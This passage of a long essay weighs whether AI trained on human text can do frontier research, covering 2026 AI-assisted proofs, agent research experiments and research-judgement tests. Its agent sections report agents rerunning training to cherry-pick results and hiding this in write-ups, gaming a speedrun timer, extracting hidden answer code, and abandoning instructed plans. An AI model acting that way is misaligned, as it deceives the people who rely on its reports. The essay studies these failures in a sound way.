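Others point out that an agent can retain what it finds indefinitely in notes or a database. Byrnes replies that storing information is different from acquiring new ways of thinking, and that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. This argument is persuasive about expertise, but perhaps less so about science as a whole, which accumulates in writing. But each new scientist still needs years of study to use what earlier ones wrote, and that study changes the scientist's brain.

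The strongest objection is that developers can update the weights. A model could work something out in context, write it up as training data and then learn from it by gradient descent. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has published a faster method, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a small change to the model's weights. Byrnes does not deny that such a system might work, but the learning would then come from the procedure that updates the weights, not from anything the model had acquired by imitating people. Byrnes also says the argument does not show that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

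With those limits, the argument is plausible, but it is a weaker objection to automating AI research than it first appears. Many AI research projects take weeks and combine methods already in the literature, so a model with good notes may not need to learn much that is fundamentally new. Companies also train new models several times a year and can include the results of earlier projects in the training data. The argument would matter most if a research programme went far beyond existing knowledge, as Einstein's did between 1907 and 1915, before the next model was trained.

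## Mathematical discoveries made with AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These results are evidence on whether a model first trained on human writing is limited to ordinary ability.

### The generate-and-check loop

The first well-known discoveries of this kind came from FunSearch, a simple method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It pairs a language model with a program that scores the model's suggestions. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid, three points wide in every direction, with no three on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest known set at the time had 496.

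FunSearch worked like this:

1. A researcher wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The model only had to write the short function that assigns the priorities.
2. FunSearch put two of the better functions so far into a prompt and had the model write another.
3. It ran the new function and counted the points in the resulting set.
4. It stored the function with its score and returned to step 2.

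FunSearch also kept several separate populations of functions so that one early success did not eliminate every other idea. After about a million suggestions, it found a set of 512 points. It used an ordinary code-writing model of the time, whose weights never changed.

The loop produces programs far better than the model's typical output because it saves each improvement. Suppose a suggestion has a 1% chance of improving on the best program so far, and a record takes 20 improvements. The chance of making all 20 in a single attempt is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the loop saves each improvement before looking for the next, it needs about 100 suggestions per improvement, or 2,000 in total. The model's typical suggestion also gets better as the examples in the prompt improve.

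All this depends on reliable scoring. If the scorer also accepted 2% of the suggestions that improved nothing, about two thirds of the accepted changes would be worthless, and the chance that 20 accepted changes were all real improvements would be about 1 in 3 billion. Cap sets don't have this problem because a computer can count the points and check every line.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, used stronger models and could rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method takes only 46, but it can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix because it assumes that *ab* equals *ba*, which is false for matrices. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up some of the code that trains its Gemini models, which shortened their training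 by about 1%.

A proof has no score that rises gradually, but a computer can check each of the smaller statements that make up a long proof if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Three of the four results below have Lean proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, one would expect about 37,607,950,000 primes up to a trillion, and the true number is only about 38,000 lower. As Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is a million when *n* is a trillion.

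On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's Claude models. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and had planned since student days to work on the problem eventually. Stepanov had found a new proof of a related theorem, about curves instead of whole numbers, by constructing a function that is zero many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes.

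Claude then proposed imitating the repetition with a chain of *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain would be about √*X* links long for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or about a million links for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge thinks this step will astonish mathematicians most. By then the work had moved into a branch of number theory that Alpöge knew only slightly, and Alpöge says Claude was far ahead near the end. Their timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before they finished.

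Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running a second, independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and statements behind them. The checks found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which six checkers accepted.

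Few people expected this so soon. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude had raised the proportion of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, but the company did not expect that Claude's techniques would lead to a full proof. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include this hypothesis, by the end of the year.

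Williams also reports that Alessandro Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, Masullo proved the result first, and the AI-assisted proof is a case of simultaneous discovery.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the obvious way takes *n*³ multiplications. Strassen showed in 1969 that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method to blocks within blocks reduces the total for large matrices to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Rafael Pass (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that the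 best upper bound before OpenAI's work was 2.371177.

OpenAI's models lowered the bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in a preprint of 2 October (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

Pass re-proved the October result in a way that makes its main step easy to follow. Suppose we want the products of one polynomial *A* with many others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. Instead of multiplying *A* by each of them, we multiply it by *c* differences, *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on. Multiplying by *z* only moves each coefficient along by one place, so it costs nothing. We then shift the results by suitable amounts and add them, and nearly everything cancels:

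(*AP*₁ − *zAP*₂) + *z*(*AP*₂ − *zAP*₃) + … = *AP*₁ − *z*^*c* *AP*₍*c*+1₎

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap, so we can read off *AP*₁ and use the differences to work out the others one at a time. This gives *c* + 1 products from *c* multiplications. The coefficients between the two remaining products are all zero, which leaves room for part of another product.

The price is that each polynomial becomes slightly longer. Pass repeats the step in many variables and weighs the savings against the extra length. The method can reach any exponent above

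(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

which gives these values:

| *c* | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| No limit | 2.250 |

With *c* = 10, the method already beats the record people had reached after more than 50 years. Students meet the cancelling sum early in a mathematics degree. OpenAI's proof combined a version of this step with a theory Strassen published in 1988, so specialists had known most of what the proof needed for decades. The algorithm is useless in practice because it is faster only for unimaginably large matrices.

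Mathematicians quickly understood OpenAI's October proof, which showed that fast matrix multiplication algorithms exist but didn't construct one. Before the end of the month, explicit algorithms were published by Pass and by Amir Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three other mathematicians showed that this kind of argument can't lower the exponent below 9/4, but left open whether another kind could.

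The November proof is harder to follow. It is 111 pages long and relies on companion papers. Maier explains that it assumes a method that beats 9/4, then uses that method to shrink a certain kind of network for testing whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method can exist. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson calls this the bigger of two shocks. He had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

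The theorem about testing lists may be important in its own right. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that it resolves a 1970s question about the minimum size of circuits, and that two outside mathematicians noticed this after OpenAI missed it. If so, the model produced a valuable result that nobody had asked for, but people had to recognize its value.

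### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can factor large numbers much faster than ordinary computers can with any known method, because factoring has a hidden repeating pattern that quantum computers can detect. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that no such advantage exists for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have a pattern. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that most researchers already believed the conjecture.

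The chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of its input, and its degree is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a substantial effect on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, find the most important of the remaining bits, and continue until the value hardly varied. It would need more steps than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

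Physical Superintelligence (PSI), an American company, chose the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for a research system it had built. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes the system as running a non-public Anthropic model. The system found a proof on the third day and then improved it twice, as InternetUA reports in *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). All three versions passed a check in Lean. People had worked on the conjecture for more than 15 years and had proved special cases. Aaronson had once written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. Four researchers who had proved one of the special cases are preparing a shorter account of the AI's proof.

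### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures let a recipient confirm who sent a message. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, less than a billionth of a billionth as much.

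The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Specialists cannot confirm an attack by forging a signature if carrying it out in full still takes too much computation, so they have to examine the argument and its estimate of the computation required. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

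At a salary of $200,000 a year, $100,000 would pay one cryptographer for six months. The attack therefore did not depend on making so many cheap attempts that no human team could have afforded them.

### Whether the ideas were new

Some of the proofs mainly combine known ideas. The October matrix result is the clearest case, since its parts are familiar. The Riemann proof also draws heavily on existing mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the argument, lists the tools for the proof's hardest estimate as theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from another established part of number theory. But nobody had used a chain of √*X* theta lifts in this way.

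Williams thinks it is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, and even that assumes 13 statements without proof. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. A connection alone would therefore be a major achievement.

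The best candidate for an entirely new idea is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which it released with 371 other results in October. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper the night it was released and sent first impressions to Scott Aaronson, who posted them on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026). Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and thought its central construction, a way of encoding information, was completely new and bizarre. It resembled neither of the two codes that specialists would have tried, though Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural code might also work.

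Voting and choosing the right specialist, two mechanisms from Abreu and colleagues' artificial world of experts, can't explain any of these results, because no specialist had the answer. Combining different specialists' knowledge could explain the matrix and Riemann proofs, although this would require combining vastly more knowledge than the two-fact questions in that experiment did. The new code may go beyond combining existing knowledge and be an example of what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery.

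### What follows for the ceiling

Solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades is tail-level research, and all of the systems that did this began by learning to predict human text. So imitation at the start of training puts no general limit on what a finished system can do. This refutes the third premise as a claim about today's AI systems, though it could still be true of imitation alone.

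Researchers cannot tell from these successes alone how much imitation, reinforcement learning, search and human guidance each contributed. AlphaGo's developers could compare versions of their program with different parts removed. Researchers could run a similar test by giving a base model the same proof checker, tools and number of attempts as the finished system, then checking which problems it could still solve. If a base model with enough attempts proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, reinforcement learning would have improved the system's efficiency more than it added new ability.

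The amount of human guidance varied. Alpöge knew the subject well and spent weeks directing the work. In May, by contrast, OpenAI settled the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture with what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls a straightforward query to a chatbot. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Experts called the AI's method "clever" and "elegant". Expert guidance is therefore not always necessary, though it may have been for the Riemann hypothesis.

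People chose these problems, or at least made them famous, so the results hardly test the ability to think of a good problem, which is the first of the eight abilities that Shockley multiplied together. They do test a smaller version of that skill, because a long proof requires many choices about which intermediate statement to try next, and most of those choices fail. Claude's proposal to use √*X* theta lifts was such a choice, and a proof checker could not have suggested it.

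Published discoveries also leave out the failures, which companies have little reason to list. A single proof is enough to refute a claimed limit on what AI can discover, but an AI researcher's usefulness depends on how often it succeeds. Still, the successes are too frequent to be one lucky run. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another major conjecture on the same day: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The two proofs give different bounds, so they probably use different arguments.

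AI results have been less reliable when no computer checked the proof. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. For example, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October because of a sign error. The same systems that solve famous problems also make convincing mistakes, which no program can detect in most sciences.

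Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Williams points out that improving AI models involves similar mathematical optimization. AI research also includes open-ended work, and AI systems have so far done much worse at that.

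## Agents asked to do original AI research

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, and a computer runs it and adds the output to the model's input. This lets the agent plan an experiment, run it and react to the result without help. In 2026 several groups gave agents generous budgets and real problems in AI research.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had just published. Epoch AI needed a published method too recent for the models to have read about, and chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt a single weight. With SDPO, the model goes over a failed attempt with the feedback it received, such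 as an error message. Training then moves its original predictions towards those it makes with the feedback, so the model can learn which part of the attempt went wrong.

Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to start from, 3,000 hours of GPU time each, and no internet access. (GPUs are the processors that train AI models.) The agents had to come up with a new method that scored higher, write the code, run the training and interpret the results. Epoch AI then compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's:

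share of gain = (agent's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score)

For example, if the starting method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying older methods, so neither agent invented anything useful.

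The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Because results vary by chance, this makes a useless method look good. The best of ten identical runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all. Both agents also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

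Newer models scored better, but they had probably read the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never named SDPO in its account, although it had searched the code it was given for that term. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Agents that already had the idea still could not make it work as well as its inventors did, so coming up with it was evidently not the only difficulty.

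It is less clear how the agents compare with ordinary researchers. The agents fell well short of SDPO, but SDPO is one of the ideas that worked, out of all those that people tried in the same period. Most researchers with 3,000 hours of GPU time would probably not have invented anything as good either.

### Answering the question of an unpublished paper

Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. An agent worked on each question, and an author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, graded the result like a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues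 call this a *shadow evaluation*.

One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The goal was to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction relies on.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit for GPUs, full access to the web and the ability to delegate work to subagents. They had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after both agents handed in papers that their own reviewing subagents had marked "weak reject". The experts' grades were lower still:

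| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent also produced a finding that interested its grader. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not.

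Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five reasons for the failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. Both relied on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples, which the graders considered a serious flaw.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When a review attacked the basis of a paper, they added caveats and made smaller claims. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, noticed that each rejected hypothesis gave way to a more limited and duller one.
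- They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables of data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
- They managed their time and money badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewing subagent had rejected the paper again.
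- They stopped following instructions. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours and one method. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents, to check whether the model or the software around it had caused the poor results. Sol found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the mostly artificial shifts Opus 4.8 had used. But its experiments, like Opus 4.8's, were too small, and it contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

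### How much two papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for 30% of such questions, the collaborators' median forecast, would still fail on both of two questions 49% of the time. At a 50% success rate, it would fail on both 25% of the time. The repeat adds less evidence than a paper on a third question would have, because it reused one of the two questions.

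The grades and logs are more informative than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same mistakes recurred in every run. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The task also required a paper, so an agent with no good result could not report that it had none. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published the reviews so that others can judge.

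Some papers by AI have passed peer review. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, another AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology, another AI company, had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, with some human help in preparing it. But acceptance is a noisy signal of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. Someone who submits ten weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not mention the rejections. The shadow evaluations avoid this problem because Kirgis and colleagues committed to reporting the grades that experts on the question gave to particular papers.

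### Where agents match or beat people

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train a network to sort small pictures into ten categories with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on a single GPU. Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, by training on shrunken pictures at first and switching to full size later. Shrunken pictures take less computation, which more than makes up for the slightly longer training they require. The trick is standard in speedruns on larger pictures, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records. Fable 5 found it in four of its five runs. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not improve on the record. Opus 4.8 listed the same trick among its ideas but wrongly assumed that the best existing programs already used it.

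Fable 5 also broke the spirit of the rules. It moved some of the work to before the clock started, resubmitted its program until it ran on a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause so that the GPU could cool down before the timed run. The scoring program recorded a 22% improvement, which fell to 7.6% after people removed these changes. Fable 5 mostly made them after finishing its legitimate work, when the software prompted it to keep improving its score.

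A larger experiment used the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models a total of 153 times without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and people had reduced this to 2,600:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
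|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, but Fable 5's lead is far larger than that. Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of automated audits. It had designed the rules to prevent tricks that agents had used in earlier experiments. For instance, to claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from starting points it could not change, and the average result had to pass.

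Almost all the models had the same ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran better experiments and judged the results better, which is part of research taste. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

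Agents have already beaten people at some tasks of this kind. *TTT-Discover*, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, made a program used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human version. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, the experts who set the task said the method's strategy was similar to the best human one but "executed better".

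Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers on a question closer to ordinary research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, which resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI more capable than themselves. A program scored each method by the performance of the strong model it produced. Kirgis and colleagues list these trials among the cases in which agents beat human experts, although the comparison with people was limited. The agents could test every idea against the same score, but most questions in alignment, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, have no score that researchers trust.

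### Results since October

Agents are improving quickly on scored tasks. PostTrainBench, for example, tests how well they can fine-tune small language models. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026).

The newest evidence on tasks without a clear measure of success is mixed. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR still rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks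 from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs.

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with stronger models. Both of their papers predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. However, METR's results suggest that the weakness in judgement remains.

### What separates the successes from the failures

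| Task | Feedback during the work | What success required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Training time | A known trick from a related task | Record cut by 7.6% |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Steps needed | Known techniques, well combined | Up to 82% of the gap closed |
| Inventing a training method | Test score | A new method | At most 15% of the gain |
| Unpublished papers | Reviews by AI | A new finding and a convincing case for it | Both rejected |

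A measurable target helps but is not sufficient, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still failed. Their budget was not too small either. Fable 5 had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method, while its best nanoGPT run lasted 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or at most about 1,700 hours of GPU time.

Task length does not explain the pattern either, because that nanoGPT run was longer than the six days the agents had for the unpublished papers. But a speedrun consists of many short experiments with clear results, so an agent soon sees when a change has made things worse and can return to the last version that worked. When writing a paper, it can spend days on a bad approach without any such signal. How long an agent must work without feedback therefore probably matters more than the task's total length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents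 completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so agents are likely to go wrong during long stretches without feedback.

The need for a new idea is the explanation that fits the results best. The speedruns rewarded agents for combining published techniques, as one would expect from reinforcement learning experiments on small models. The nanoGPT agents also started from a program that included Muon, a training algorithm that people developed through original research and that cut training time by 21% when it was introduced. Starting without Muon would have been a harder test. Some of the speedrun results may also partly reflect memory, since Fable 5 could reproduce the entire previous CIFAR-10 record from its training data.

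The need for new ideas is only part of the explanation, because Fable 5 could not match SDPO's results even when given the paper. It is also hard to draw conclusions from Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected its 2%, although it had the best result in the nanoGPT speedrun.

The nanoGPT result casts more doubt on the fourth premise, that ordinary ability does not automate frontier research. Fable 5 closed most of a gap that people had opened, using ideas that nearly every other model also had. If much AI progress comes from this kind of work, careful execution of ordinary ideas could automate a large part of it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research instead.

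### Whether an ordinary researcher would fail like this

Some of the failures are familiar from human research, where many people test ideas on too little data, report the best of several runs and exaggerate the novelty of their work. Nguyen, the expert who graded the paper on tables of data, objected that its agent had concluded from trying a few signals that no signal could work, a mistake a student might make in a first draft.

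The agents are more like a very fast research engineer with poor judgement than an average scientist. An ordinary doctoral student can't read the literature, write the code and run hundreds of experiments in less than a week. But a student who still had money and time would be unlikely to declare a paper finished just after its tenth bad review.

The agents were weak at three of Shockley's eight abilities: recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, and profiting from criticism. Suppose an agent is twice as good as a typical researcher at the other five but only a tenth as good at these three. Multiplying the eight gives 2⁵ × 0.1³, or about 3% of the researcher's output. If the three weak abilities improved to half the researcher's level, the agent's output would be four times the researcher's. The numbers are invented, but they show how agents could go from nearly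 useless to very productive without becoming exceptional at anything.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may judge time poorly because they were trained on human data and have not learned how much they can do in an hour. With three hours left, a person can only polish a paper, while an agent could rewrite it many times. This would be a limit of training on human text, but not one caused by the writers' ordinary ability, since agents trained on text by the best scientists would misjudge time in the same way. Practice on long tasks might correct it. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks, had already revealed impatience and poor management of resources in the older models Claude 4 and GPT-5, so developers have not solved the problem quickly.

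Agents' dishonesty seems to depend on the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that the unpublished papers offered no score to manipulate. If so, agents might be least trustworthy on the tasks they do best, unless people design the scoring as carefully as Prime Intellect did.

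The agents assessed their own work poorly. Their reviewing subagents found many of the faults that the experts later found, including the hand-picked examples, but listed them among a dozen or more minor complaints, and the agents treated all of them as equally important. Kirgis and colleagues think developers might be able to use AI reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning, if the reviews reliably distinguish good research from bad. The experiment can't show whether they do, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting every draft it saw.

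## Whether models can tell good research ideas from ordinary ones

Generating many ideas helps a laboratory only if someone can pick out the best ones from their descriptions, before the laboratory uses compute to test the rest.

Suppose one idea in 100 is excellent, and a laboratory can test only the tenth of its ideas that a judge ranks highest. If the ideas' true values and the judge's scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the judge picks the better of two random ideas with a probability of

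1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A judge's accuracy on pairs of ideas then determines how often an excellent idea gets tested:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation | Chance that an excellent idea gets tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 31% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 85% |

The last two rows use the accuracy of the best model and of human experts on TASTE, a test of research judgement. The pairs in TASTE are easier to judge than random pairs, so the model and the experts would both do worse in this example.

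### Agreeing with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 such questions, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection reduced each set of 80 to three.

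Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, but in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal.

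The final test has 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person pointed the same way 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy. Baig and colleagues then had 19 models predict the preferences:

| Models released | Number of models | Range of accuracy | Average |
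|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 41 to 56% | 50% |
| April to June 2026 | 7 | 46 to 60% | 53% |
| July 2026 | 7 | 48 to 59% | 52% |

Newer models were no better than older ones, although models improved greatly at programming and mathematics over the same nine months.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5, the best model, scored 60%, and there is about an even chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would do as well. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals. But Fable 5 probably has some ability, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The experts scored 17 points higher than Fable 5, a gap that chance can't easily explain.

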